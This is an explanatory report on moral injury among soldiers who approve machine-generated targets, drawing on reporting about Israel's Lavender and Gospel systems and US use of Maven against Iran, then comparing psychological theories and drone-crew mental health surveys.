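# Moral Injury Among Soldiers Who Approve Machine-Generated Targets

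## What approving a machine-generated target involves, and what moral injury is

Moral injury is the lasting guilt, shame, anger or loss of trust that can follow when people do, witness, fail to prevent or are ordered to carry out something they believe is wrong. Clinicians developed the idea while working with combat veterans. In the past few years, some military personnel have taken on a different job, approving machine-generated targets. Software sorts intelligence data and proposes a person, building or object to attack, and a human must agree before anyone strikes it. The approvers are intelligence analysts, targeting officers and commanders. Most do not fire weapons themselves, and some spend very little time on each decision.

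Israel used software of this kind in Gaza in 2021, and on a far larger scale after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. The United States has used it against Iran since February 28, 2026. Whether approving targets can cause moral injury depends a good deal on what approvers see and what they can stop, which varies from one step of the process to the next.

### One target, from data to strike

The most detailed public account is +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call that draws on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. It describes Lavender, a program that marked people in Gaza as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Fortune (2024) summarised the findings but said it could not verify them. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank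 RUSI, says outsiders cannot fully check such claims without access to the systems. The Israeli army disputes much of the story.

The process starts with data collection, long before an approver sees anything. Lavender drew on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Fourteen months into the war, a Washington Post investigation described a shared store of intercepted communications, satellite footage and other records that soldiers call "the pool". Approvers rely on this data, including its mistakes. For example, a Hamas member might give his phone to a son or an older brother, and the data would still tie the number to the Hamas member. B., a senior officer who used Lavender, said this was the most common source of Lavender's errors.

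The officers said that Lavender then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they resembled known militants. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant raised the rating, as did frequent changes of phone or address. Humans choose the examples from which the software learns and the rating above which a person becomes a target, but an analyst checking one name at a time cannot see either choice. Both choices changed who ended up on the list. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the training data included civil defence workers, which made the program more likely to pick out civilians with similar patterns of communication. B. said that the army attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets, and that looser settings flagged police officers and civil defence staff.

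The program nominates people as targets. Four of the officers said it had marked about 37,000 people, most of them junior. B. said this was the peak and that the number changed with the threshold. The army denied that any such kill list existed. A second program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked marked people and alerted a targeting officer when one of them entered their family home. People could have wide discretion over whom to track. One source said he added some 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped.

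The way officers vetted its targets made Lavender notorious. In earlier wars an officer had to cross-check evidence that a person was a senior militant, find his address and establish when he was at home. About two weeks into the 2023 war, according to the officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the program had chosen a name. For junior suspects, officers only had to check that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. B. said that he gave each target about 20 seconds, that hearing a voice was usually enough, and that he did dozens a day. This check let him reject a woman, but not identify a man whom the software had marked by mistake.

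The 20-second figure is one officer's description of his own routine, although *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, a follow-up article in +972 Magazine, attributes it to "intelligence officers" in general. The error rate of about 10 percent comes from the sample and concerns only affiliation, not whether the man was at home when the bomb fell or who was with him. If the rate held, an officer who approved thirty names in a day approved about three wrong ones, and knew this at the time but could not tell which three. A source who used Lavender said that the army treated mistakes "statistically". The short check also saved time, since going through 37,000 names once takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and 1,850 hours at three minutes each.

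The Washington Post's sources said that vetting a recommendation from Lavender or its sister system, the Gospel, took between three minutes and five hours, in a target centre where about 300 soldiers worked around the clock. At the start of the war, the requirement for human-derived intelligence to support each Lavender prediction fell from two pieces to one. One soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any corroboration, and another source said that at times the only required check was the target's sex. Both investigations reported that checks shrank, sometimes to confirming only that the target was a man, but neither shows how often that happened.

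The army gives a different account. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024), in a statement updated in October 2026, says that a trained human analyst always identifies the target, that an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification, and that a person's presence in Lavender cannot be the sole ground for attacking him. In its reply to the Guardian newspaper, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" and denied using artificial intelligence to predict whether someone is a terrorist. That denial is hard to reconcile with a lecture obtained by +972 Magazine, in which the head of an Israeli military data science centre described ranking people by their likeness to known militants and then setting a threshold. He too stressed that humans make the decisions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal analysis of the two accounts, observes that the army does not appear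 to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. Outsiders have only the army's written procedure and anonymous testimony from which to judge the length and quality of the human check, and both could be accurate if the army did not follow its procedure.

After a target is vetted, the strike itself must be approved. Under the IDF's rules, an operational commander makes that decision, rather than the analyst who identified the target, after weighing military, legal and humanitarian considerations. According to the Washington Post, an analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but the daily reports sent to senior commanders did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source.

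The commander also has to weigh expected civilian deaths. The army says that it does this separately for every strike. Officers told +972 Magazine that in the first weeks the number permitted for a junior suspect was fixed in advance, at 15 by one account and 20 by another. The Washington Post described a tool used to estimate the risk to civilians in a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings. Analysts estimated how many people were present in a district by counting phones connected to a nearby cell tower, then divided that by the number thought to live there. If the result was 25 percent or less, the tool showed green and the building could go to a commander. Suppose that 1,000 people live in a district, half of them children without phones, and that 200 adults and 200 children have stayed. The true figure is 40 percent, but the tower counts only 200 phones, so the estimate is 20 percent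 and the tool shows green. A commander who relies on it still makes the decision, but with an estimate that is half the true figure.

Once a name had been approved, B. had little further part in the attack. He recalled that the air force would come at five in the morning and bomb the houses his unit had marked. The officers said that on several occasions the air force bombed a house when the marked man was not inside, because nobody had verified his location in real time.

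Damage assessment is the last step, and the least is publicly known about it. For the Iran campaign, Sky News Arabia's *مسؤول أميركي* ("US official") relays a Wall Street Journal report that AI tools helped the US military assess battle damage as well as choose targets. For Gaza, B. described learning at the end of a day that another thousand people had died, most of them civilians, but that total would not have told him what happened to any one person he had approved as a target. This matters because moral injury depends on what people come to believe about their own part in a death.

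### How far the approver decides

Lavender marks people, while the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) marks buildings and other objects. Brumfiel (2023), in *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*, reported that the Gospel's recommendations go to a human analyst, who decides whether to pass them on. Tal Mimran, a law lecturer who has worked for the Israeli government on targeting, told him that a group of 20 officers might once have produced 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, whereas the Gospel and its associated systems could suggest around 200 in 10 to 12 days. Mimran expected analysts under that kind of pressure to be more likely to accept the machine's advice, whether or not it was correct. Brumfiel also reported that Israeli analysts had not kept records of the candidates they rejected, so the system's early version had plenty of examples of targets but few of things that only looked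 like targets, a flaw that a reviewer could not easily see.

The IDF says that the analyst who reviews the Gospel's suggestions must independently examine the basis for each one and may draw on further sources. A case that takes five hours surely involves some of that work. However, RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* notes that media sources describe the analyst as merely confirming the target before it goes to a commander.

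American commanders gave a similar assurance about Iran. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI tools sifted vast amounts of data in seconds but humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot (TRT World, *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'*). His spokesman said that AI did the initial screening, which freed human analysts for verification (Manson, 2026, *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*). US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, a targeting and command platform from Palantir. The total reached 13,000 after a month, and former officials told O'Connor that the humans behind the systems may have been unable to keep up (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

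A strike on the first day shows that people can approve a target without information that could have stopped them. Two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Pentagon has not released its investigation, but in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), officials who took part in it described findings of outdated intelligence, compressed planning, cuts to civilian protection staff and too much reliance on AI. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026). Zee News' *Did AI and preventable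 intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, adds that Maven had cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that some staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent records. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software. People approved the strike, and nothing public shows that the software chose the school by itself.

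B. and the Minab staff both gave what might be called nominal approval, meaning they signed off without the time, information or authority to judge a target independently. B. could have looked further, but he had been told he didn't need to, and the queue discouraged it. The Minab staff, if the officials are right, had real authority but bad information. An Israeli analyst who spent five hours on a building and could refuse to approve it would not be a nominal approver. These differences are likely to affect how each of them later thinks about a wrongful death.

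### What moral injury is

Jonathan Shay, a psychiatrist who treated American veterans of the Vietnam War, introduced the term "moral injury" in the 1990s. According to *Moral orienting systems*, he attributed the injury to a betrayal of "what's right" by people in power, and held that it could destroy a soldier's trust in himself, in others and in the world. Brett Litz, a clinical psychologist, and his colleagues widened the idea in 2009. They defined moral injury as the lasting impact of perpetrating, failing to prevent, witnessing or learning about "acts that transgress deeply held moral beliefs and expectations". Under this definition, soldiers may see themselves as the wrongdoers rather than as the people wronged. They proposed that self-blame, guilt and shame link the event to later problems such as depression and suicidal thinking.

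Many later writers define moral injury to include both transgression and betrayal by a legitimate authority. *Chaplaincy, Spiritual Care and Moral Injury* does so, and lists shame, guilt, lost trust and spiritual or existential conflict as core symptoms, with depression, anxiety, anger and social withdrawal as secondary ones.

Any of these routes could lead to moral injury in an approver. Signing might count as perpetrating. Passing a name after 20 seconds, when a longer look was possible, might count as failing to prevent. Few approvers using a system like Lavender would witness the result, but they could learn of it from the news or a colleague. Shay's account could also apply to an officer who trusted superiors when they said the system was accurate enough, and later concluded that they should never have asked him to rely on it.

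Under all of these definitions, the standard is the person's own. An approver who thinks a strike was right has no transgression to suffer from, even if it killed a civilian, but one who thinks it was wrong may suffer even if a military lawyer cleared it. What the approver knows also matters, since someone who never learns that a target was a mistake may have nothing particular to be troubled by, beyond the general knowledge that some targets were.

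The event and the injury are separate, and researchers call the event a "potentially morally injurious event". *Moral trauma, moral distress, moral injury, and moral injury disorder*, a review of definitions, describes how such an event can conflict with what a person morally expected, with lasting emotional, social and spiritual effects. *Compromised Conscience*, a review of research on police officers, firefighters and paramedics, says that the mechanisms of moral injury remain unknown. It also gives the usual military examples of these events, including disproportionate violence, harm to civilians and betrayal by an organisation. Many approvers in Gaza and in the Iran campaign therefore probably experienced potentially morally injurious events, but this doesn't establish how many were injured.

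Unlike moral injury, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is a psychiatric diagnosis. Under DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, it requires exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence, followed by symptoms such as intrusive memories, avoidance and heightened alertness. Repeated exposure to distressing details through a screen counts only if it is part of the person's work. An analyst who watches strike footage every day might therefore meet the exposure requirement, but an officer who hears a man's voice for a few seconds and moves on to the next name probably would not, whatever he later feels about it. The two conditions overlap, since guilt, shame and distorted self-blame are also among the symptoms of PTSD, and one person can have both. But screening approvers only for PTSD could miss someone who cannot forgive himself but has no flashbacks.

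### How researchers measure it, and what an approver could answer

Researchers have relied heavily on the Moral Injury Events Scale, a questionnaire of nine statements that respondents rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). *Negative Posttrauma Cognitions Mediate the Association Between Morally Injurious Events*, a study of veterans in treatment, describes the scale's three parts: four statements about the respondent's own transgressions, two about other people's, and three about betrayal.

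Despite its name, the scale measures distress as well as events. *Veterans' positive parenting practices and satisfaction over time* notes that some items concern what happened ("I acted in ways that violated my own moral code") and others the reaction to it ("I am troubled by having acted in ways that violated my moral code"). The four items on one's own conduct form two such pairs, one about acts and one about failures to act. An approver who strongly agrees that he broke his own code, both by acting and by failing to act, but is not troubled at all would score 6, 1, 6 and 1, an average of 3.5. An approver who is unsure about everything could score 3, 4, 3 and 4, which gives the same average. Among the veterans surveyed in these two studies, answers to the four items were very closely correlated (the usual index of consistency was .90 and .94, where 1 is the maximum), so the problem may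 have been small. But approvers might be the very group in which violating one's code and being troubled by it do not go together.

The item "I acted in ways that violated my own moral code or values" fits an approver only if he thinks of signing as his own act. An Israeli analyst who has learned that commanders make the decision could honestly disagree with it. The items about failing to do something one should have done seem easier to endorse, because someone who checked only that the target was male knows what he left unchecked. The betrayal items about leaders and fellow service members suit an approver who feels that others put him in an impossible position. The third betrayal item, about people outside the military, might loosely cover a software contractor, but no item covers misplaced trust in a database.

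The items about other people's conduct ask about having "witnessed" immoral acts, and many approvers witness nothing. A civilian adaptation is broader. *The contribution of moral injury to Israeli teachers' mental health difficulties* describes the same two items as covering acts that the respondent has only learned about. A military survey that asks only about witnessed acts could record an approver as unexposed even if he spent weeks reading about the strikes he had helped to prepare.

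The newer Moral Injury Outcome Scale measures exposure to an event separately from its effects. *Moral injury in animal care workers* explains that a single question covers the event and lets respondents tick more than one kind of involvement, while separate sets of items measure shame and violated trust. Researchers have since published thresholds for how high a score must be to count as a case. This scale is probably better for approvers because it could identify those who were exposed but not injured, which the older scale cannot do cleanly. It could also distinguish officers who are ashamed of themselves from those who no longer trust their commanders. It still depends on respondents seeing the event as morally wrong.

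This raises two questions. The first, an empirical one, is whether approvers suffer moral injury, given that their part in a killing may last only a few seconds and other people complete it. The second is what their guilt, or lack of it, proves about responsibility. An approver who feels guilty may have recognised something true about what he did, or he may feel agent-regret, the regret of a person who caused a harm without being at fault. An approver who feels no guilt may be blameless, or he may have overlooked his own part in the decision because a machine was involved. Possibly nobody in the chain is fairly to blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. In that case, it is unclear what an approver's feelings could be evidence of.

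## Competing predictions about whether approvers will be injured

Little research bears directly on approvers. In *Conscientious Centaurs* (2025), Jonathan Alexander, a US Navy chaplain writing about autonomous weapons, noted that the only data on moral distress and new military technology came from drone crews, who watch their targets and fire on them. Most approvers do neither. Several writers have proposed reasons why people somewhat removed from a killing would or would not suffer moral injury, and these reasons lead to opposite predictions about someone like B., the Israeli officer who approved a name in about 20 seconds. The test case below is an approver who sees a name, a score and perhaps a phone number, but never a face, and who does not carry out the bombing.

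### If the machine carries the burden

The simplest prediction is that software will reduce moral injury. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, wrote in *Army of None* that if autonomous weapons bore the burden of killing, "fewer soldiers would presumably suffer from moral injury", a passage that Alexander quotes. If a machine finds the target and decides to fire, fewer people have reason to believe they did or allowed something wrong.

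Scharre did not recommend using autonomous weapons to reduce moral injury. In The Cipher Brief's interview *A Revolution in Artificial Intelligence*, he asked whether people who attributed the decision to the robot would end up killing more, and he suggested that moral injury might even be a good thing because it means that we are moral actors. Cappuccio, Galliott and Alnajjar (2022) also accept in *A Taste of Armageddon* that autonomous weapons could in principle reduce the risk, but they mainly ask whether armies are therefore obliged to use them.

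Scharre was writing about weapons that choose their own targets. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that an autonomous weapon makes its own decisions about whom to kill. In a 2018 Carnegie Council talk about his book *Army of None*, he contrasted the Israeli Harpy drone with a missile that finds its own route to an enemy ship after a person has picked the ship out, perhaps from satellite imagery. The Harpy can search for radars over hundreds of kilometres for up to two and a half hours, so the person who launches it need not know where any radar is.

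A person who approves a machine-generated target agrees to one particular target, as with the ship. But B. knew little more about the men on his list than a Harpy operator knows about a radar. Since he still signed, the burden had not passed to the machine in Scharre's sense. An approver may still feel less responsible for a death because software did most of the finding and reasoning. This fits Scharre's remark in a lecture, reported by Stanford News (2019), that warfare is pushing people back from the battlefield "not just physically but also cognitively".

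Trust in the software could strengthen this effect. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (2026) argues that a run of successful operations may lead soldiers to trust a system too much and rely on its output instead of staying vigilant themselves. An approver who believes the software is nearly always right has little reason to think he did wrong. He is protected only as long as he believes this, and the army had estimated from its own sample that Lavender's error rate was about 10 percent.

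*Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems in Resource-Limited Environments*, by Umlauf, Remley and colleagues, proposes AI support for military medics who must choose whom to treat when casualties overwhelm them, partly to reduce moral injury. The medic still decides. He will fail some patients whatever he does, and good advice may help him fail fewer. This benefit may not extend to approvers, because an approver can decline a target, and software that brings him thirty names a day creates decisions he would not otherwise have faced.

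So approvers could be worse off even if Scharre is right about the total number of injured soldiers. If 1,000 soldiers make ten lethal decisions each, and every decision carries a 1 percent chance of moral injury, about 96 soldiers would suffer it. If software lets 100 approvers make the same 10,000 decisions, at 100 each, about 63 would suffer it. The army would have fewer injured soldiers, but each decision-maker's risk would rise from about 10 percent to 63 percent. The 1 percent figure is invented, and real risks would not accumulate so neatly. Still, if software multiplies an approver's decisions by ten, it has to cut the harm from each one to about a tenth to leave him no worse off.

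A minor role does not always protect people either. *Crimes of Dispassion*, an article on autonomous weapons, discusses Claude Eatherly, the American pilot who scouted the weather over Hiroshima before the bombing and felt immense guilt about it. This is a single case, though, and Eatherly knew exactly what had followed from his flight.

### Distance, and what the approver sees

An older argument for expecting little injury is that killing from a distance is easier on the killer. Dave Grossman, a retired US Army psychologist, arranged forms of killing by how hard they are on the killer, in a scheme that Christian Enemark summarises in *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury*. At one end is the close-range execution of somebody who poses no threat, where the killer can hardly deny the victim's humanity or his own responsibility. At the other are the bomber crews of the Second World War, who understood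 what their bombs did to civilians but could deny it emotionally from so far above. Air University, the US Air Force's centre for military education, retells Grossman's evidence from the American Civil War, which includes muskets that soldiers had loaded several times and never fired. The muskets are ambiguous evidence of reluctance to kill, since a frightened soldier in a noisy battle might reload without noticing that his musket had failed to go off.

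*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) describes artificial intelligence as continuing the same trend as long-range artillery, strategic bombing and precision weapons fired from afar. In a 2015 book, the military ethics researcher Jai Galliott had already added a "Drone Range" to Grossman's scheme, beyond the range of bombers, and argued that killing is easiest there. Enemark thinks this is wrong because distance makes killing easier only if the killer also perceives less, and a drone crew in the United States can see a person in Pakistan in detail, including what the missile does to his body.

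Enemark's objection is convincing for drone crews, but it supports Grossman's prediction for approvers. An approver who sees only a name and a score is far from the target and perceives almost nothing, so by both men's reasoning he should find his work easy.

However, a killing that feels easy at the time may trouble a person later. Alexander cites the psychotherapist Edward Tick, who writes that troops in distant forms of combat often feel detached from their victims and may not see them as human again until long after their service, if at all. Two years later, an approver might see a photograph of a man on his list and read that he was a civil defence worker. If distance only delays the injury, a survey taken during the war would miss it.

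Enemark himself argues that drone crews are at risk for three reasons, which he offers as possibilities that nobody has yet measured. He accepts that many people who kill suffer no moral injury. One reason depends on the camera. A crew may watch someone for hours or days before killing him, and seeing him drink tea or do his laundry makes it harder to deny that he is a person. An approver who hears a voice for a few seconds gets almost none of this.

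Enemark's other two reasons do not depend on seeing anyone. One is physical risk. Soldiers have traditionally felt entitled to kill partly because they might die themselves, and an analyst in a target centre is much safer than the man on his list. Enemark thinks this safety matters less when a strike protects troops under fire and more when the target threatens nobody at that moment. Bombing men at home at night, as officers in Gaza described, is closer to the second case. The American drone operator Brandon Bryant called it "cowardly murder" when his crew waited for five men carrying explosives to go to sleep before killing them.

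The remaining reason is that crews go home to their families after each shift, to a world where killing is forbidden, and this may make it harder for them to justify what they did at work. An approver who sleeps at home has the same routine.

On Enemark's account, then, we should expect approvers to suffer less moral injury than drone crews, but still some. It is hard to say how much, because in his examples the causes of moral injury that don't depend on seeing the victim usually occur alongside seeing him. Bryant watched the men he killed. Frank Crozier, writing in 1937 about sniping in the First World War, described guilt over killing a man who was not menacing him, but added that the telescopic sight had brought the man almost within hand-shaking distance. We can't tell from either case whether the victim's defencelessness would have been enough on its own.

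Kate Devitt (2022), who studies human-AI teams at the University of Queensland, uses the term "extreme moral witness" for someone who experiences a target's humanity intensely, feels emotionally connected to the target, and finds that harming the target challenges their own moral beliefs. Devitt attributes the problem partly to the oversight that the laws of war require, because operators have to look closely at people to check for civilians. Woolley (2025), in a thesis on remotely piloted aircraft, likewise connects the risk of moral injury to crews' repeated exposure to traumatic events.

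An officer who spends five hours on a target, perhaps reading a man's messages to his children, may therefore be at greater risk of moral injury than one who spends 20 seconds, even though the work involves only text. If so, hurried checks would protect approvers while putting the people on the list in more danger.

### Blame, lost control and betrayal

Other explanations depend more on the approver's position in the military than on what he sees. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure that he only partly controlled, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Devitt applies the term to moral injury. Her main example is a civilian case, the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber self-driving test car hit in Arizona. The software kept reclassifying her as she crossed the road. Uber had turned down the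 safety settings because alerts distracted its test drivers, and had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver had been on her phone, and she, not Uber, took the legal blame.

Devitt's military example is the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. The US military punished 12 of the 16 personnel involved, including a general, but Devitt says nobody at higher levels took responsibility for the systems that led to the attack. She calls people in the personnel's position "cooked apples", meaning people who mean well but work in conditions that make it very difficult to act well, unlike "bad apples", who kill civilians deliberately.

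If this is how moral injury comes about, the danger to an approver comes from what happens after a mistake becomes public. B. is unlikely to take the blame for any one of the thousands of deaths in Gaza. The staff who worked on the Minab school strike are more exposed, because officials have investigated it and it is known worldwide. Routine approvals would then cause few injuries, and most would cluster after scandals.

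Devitt doesn't fully explain how blame becomes moral injury. A soldier who thinks the blame is unfair would probably feel angry with the people blaming him, and would feel guilty only if he came to accept it. He might also blame himself even if no one accuses him, and Devitt counts such people among the cooked apples too. So scapegoating could worsen an existing injury, or turn guilt into anger, without having caused the injury.

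Galliott (2018), in *The soldier's tolerance for autonomous systems*, wrote in a passage quoted by Alexander that operators may be "morally injured" if an autonomous system limits their ability to oversee lethal action justly and in line with their own values. Under the shielding argument, by contrast, having less say over a killing protects a soldier.

Galliott's claim fits approvers better than operators of fully autonomous weapons, who never approve a particular target. Even a nominal approver has to agree before anyone strikes. Holding a power he cannot use well might feel worse than having no role, even though someone who could not have done otherwise has a good excuse.

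Devitt reports some indirect support from research on workplaces, where demanding jobs that give employees little control are likely to increase strain. But strain is a much broader idea than moral injury, and an exhausted analyst may have no moral complaint. The argument also requires approvers to experience the procedure as a limit on their control. B. could have looked for longer but was allowed not to, and an officer who was glad of that permission would not feel he had lost anything.

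Shay's original idea of moral injury is about the people who impose such a procedure. The version of his definition that Alexander quotes also requires high stakes, which approving people for death involves. An approver who came to see his commanders' instructions as a betrayal would probably feel anger and distrust more than shame, and might feel them even if every name he approved was correct.

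The software cannot betray the soldier in this sense, because it holds no legitimate authority. If he wrongly trusted a program, only the person who told him to rely on it could have betrayed him. Devitt, however, thinks moral injury can also come from feeling let down by the whole system of war fighting.

That broader version may be needed for Minab. If the planners and their commanders relied on the same outdated records, nobody knowingly misled the approvers, although somebody decided to cut the civilian protection staff. Betrayal also requires disagreement. An approver who thought loose rules were justified after October 7 would not feel betrayed by them unless he changed his mind. Lost control can also occur without betrayal, for example in an approver who trusts his commanders completely and believes the speed of the war left them no choice.

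### Feeling the machine's act as one's own

Alexander argues that people who work with autonomous weapons may become "enmeshed" with them and so feel morally responsible for what the weapons do. If a weapon killed unlawfully, they could suffer moral injury even though they had not chosen the target. He calls this a theoretical exploration and has no data on such operators. His argument has three parts, and some hold up better than others when a human approves each target.

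Alexander's argument draws partly on the French philosopher Bruno Latour, who described people and tools as acting together in a "collective". When a chimpanzee uses a stick to get a banana, Latour writes that the chimp plus the stick "reach" it, in the plural. Alexander applies this to a Marine and his rifle. But describing an action this way does not show how anyone feels about it. It is also unclear why the guilt should fall only on the Marine if he and the rifle act as one. Alexander answers that only the Marine has moral agency, but this restores much of the distinction between person and tool that Latour wanted to abandon.

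He also compares the operator to a company commander, who feels responsible for what his Marines do out of his sight. But a commander sends people out and then answers for their choices, whereas an approver lets through a choice that software has already made. An approver is more like an officer who countersigns a subordinate's recommendation. Because he can stop a mistake beforehand, which the commander often cannot, he may have more to reproach himself with.

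Bomb-disposal soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan gave their robots names, sometimes held funeral-like rituals for destroyed ones, and in rare cases put themselves in danger to protect them. Scientific American's *The Air Force Wants You to Trust Robots* mentions soldiers who insisted on getting the same robot back after repair. These soldiers worked alongside a physical machine that took risks for them, whereas soldiers who approve targets from a ranked list of names have no such machine to rescue or repair. The bomb-disposal soldiers also grieved for their robots, which is different from feeling guilty about something the robots did. Johnson et al., who examine how soldiers attribute human traits to military AI, note that unclassified studies are limited.

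Some of this research suggests the opposite. Alexander quotes Victoria Groom and colleagues, who found it plausible that people who steer a robot remotely feel it is part of themselves, but wrote that people respond to autonomous robots much as they respond to other people. Devitt relays an argument that human-like machines make their users feel less responsible and serve as scapegoats when things go wrong. An approver who treats Lavender as a colleague might therefore blame it and feel less guilt.

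The part that carries over best concerns moral luck, the problem that we judge people for things partly outside their control. In an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, a truck driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. We expect him to feel worse than a bystander would, and might think something was wrong with him if he didn't. His feeling is an example of agent-regret. Alexander adds the example of a man whose self-driving car kills a pedestrian while he is a passenger. MacIntosh (2015) similarly observes that soldiers may feel suicidal guilt even over killings that were justified or excusable.

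This argument is stronger when a human approves each target, because the regret then concerns a definite act. The operator of an autonomous weapon may have agreed only to a search area, but an approver can look back at a particular death and know that he agreed to it. His situation still differs from that of the driver, who sees the child, because an approver may never find out what happened. The driver was also not careless, whereas an approver who checked only that a target was male knows that he could have done more, so his guilt may be partly about a real failing. And because a commander also had to agree to the strike, an approver can tell himself that somebody else should have caught the mistake.

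### What would count against each theory

The theories' predictions differ most clearly on how the time spent on each target affects approvers. If witnessing causes the injury, approvers who study a target for hours should suffer more than those who check for 20 seconds, but if lost control causes it, the hurried ones should suffer more. Both causes could be at work, and a survey might then find similar rates in the two groups because the effects cancelled out. Researchers would need to separate the two effects, perhaps by comparing people who work only from text but have the time and authority to refuse a target with people who watch video but cannot realistically refuse.

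Devitt proposes interview questions that could help distinguish these explanations. She would ask operators when in a decision they felt responsible, when they felt free to apply their own considerations, and when they felt capable of deciding. An untroubled approver who felt neither free nor responsible would fit the shielding theory. Galliott's explanation would be more plausible if an approver felt the same lack of freedom but cannot forgive himself.

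The predictions below are for an approver who sees a name and a score but no face.

| Theory | Prediction for this approver | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shielding | Little injury, because software did most of the deciding | Approvers suffer as much per decision as soldiers who select targets themselves |
| Distance | Little injury at the time, possibly more later | Approvers who never see a victim suffer as much as drone crews who do |
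| Witnessing | Less injury than in drone crews, and more with longer vetting | Approvers who vet a target for hours suffer no more than those who take seconds, even with equal power to refuse |
| Blame | Injury mainly after a mistake becomes public | Injury is just as common where nobody has accused the approver |
| Lost control | More injury the more nominal the approval | Approvers with time, information and real power to refuse suffer as much as nominal approvers |
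| Betrayal | Anger and distrust once he thinks the procedure was wrong | Injured approvers still trust the commanders who set the procedure |
| Attachment, including moral luck | Guilt on learning of a wrongful death he approved | Approvers who learn of such a death feel no worse than colleagues who had no part in it |

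## How often drone crews suffer psychological harm

If the witnessing theory is right, drone crews should suffer more moral injury than approvers. Since about 2010, researchers, mostly in the United States, have given crews questionnaires and searched their medical records. They have found a lot of exhaustion and some distress, but usually less PTSD than among soldiers returning from Iraq and Afghanistan. Very few of the researchers asked about moral injury.

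### The Air Force surveys

The US Air Force's School of Aerospace Medicine ran most of the surveys of drone crews. In 2010 its researchers took paper questionnaires to squadrons flying armed Predator and Reaper drones, and 670 people answered, an estimated 39 percent of the crews. About 20 percent of respondents reported high distress and 5 percent reported severe PTSD symptoms. Among airmen in non-combat jobs, the figures were 11 and 2 percent, according to *Eye in the sky*, Wallace and Costello's review of research on drone operators' mental health.

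Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues (2014), in *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder*, repeated the survey online in 2012, and 1,094 people answered, an estimated 49 percent. They were pilots, sensor operators, and the mission intelligence coordinators who supply them with intelligence. On a 45-question measure of symptoms, relationships and work over the past week, 10.72 percent scored 63 or more out of 180, which the researchers counted as high distress. On the PTSD Checklist, respondents rated 17 symptoms from 1 to 5, and 17 people, or 1.57 percent, had a total of 50 or more, which the researchers counted as severe PTSD symptoms.

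Both rates were at most about half the 2010 figures. Chappelle and colleagues suggest that the Air Force may have helped by placing psychologists with top-secret clearances in the units and by making shifts more predictable. They also warn that the surveys used different methods. People may have answered differently on a form at a group meeting with researchers than alone at a computer.

In another 2014 paper, Chappelle's group reported moderate to severe PTSD symptoms in 4.3 percent of about 1,000 operators. According to Live Science's *Drone Pilots Suffer PTSD Just Like Those in Combat*, the researchers compared this with 10 to 18 percent of troops returning from deployment and 8.7 percent of the general population. The comparison with the general population is misleading, because 8.7 percent is the share of Americans expected to develop PTSD at some point in their lives, while the operators'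 checklist covers a single month. Wallace and Costello report that 3.5 percent of American adults have PTSD in a given year, slightly below the operators' figure.

Burnout was much more common than combat-related PTSD in an early Air Force survey described in WNCW's *High Levels Of 'Burnout' In U.S. Drone Pilots* (2011). Twenty-nine percent of drone pilots were burned out, and 17 percent of active-duty pilots were clinically distressed, meaning that stress was affecting their work and family lives. The officials who ran the survey found only a handful of pilots with PTSD symptoms they could link directly to combat.

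In the 2012 survey, Chappelle and colleagues asked crews to name their three main sources of stress at work. The crews named staff shortages, extra administrative duties, changing shifts and long hours, and nobody listed combat. People who worked more than 50 hours a week were about twice as likely to report high distress and about four times as likely to report severe PTSD symptoms, although the second estimate rests on 17 cases and is very uncertain. Long hours may not be the real cause, because, as the researchers point out, people who work longer also spend more time watching violence.

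### Comparisons with other troops

Otto and Webber (2013) compared Air Force drone pilots with pilots of crewed aircraft, using health records from 2003 to 2011. As Wallace and Costello summarise it, 8.2 percent of the drone pilots and 6 percent of the other pilots had a mental health problem on record, which could be a diagnosed disorder or just counselling for marital or family difficulties. After adjustment the difference was not statistically significant, and both groups had lower rates than airmen in other jobs. The PTSD comparison rests on only three cases among drone pilots and 20 among the other pilots, so the drone pilots' true rate could have been less than half the other pilots' rate or almost four times as high. This makes the study weak evidence that the two jobs carry the same risk of PTSD.

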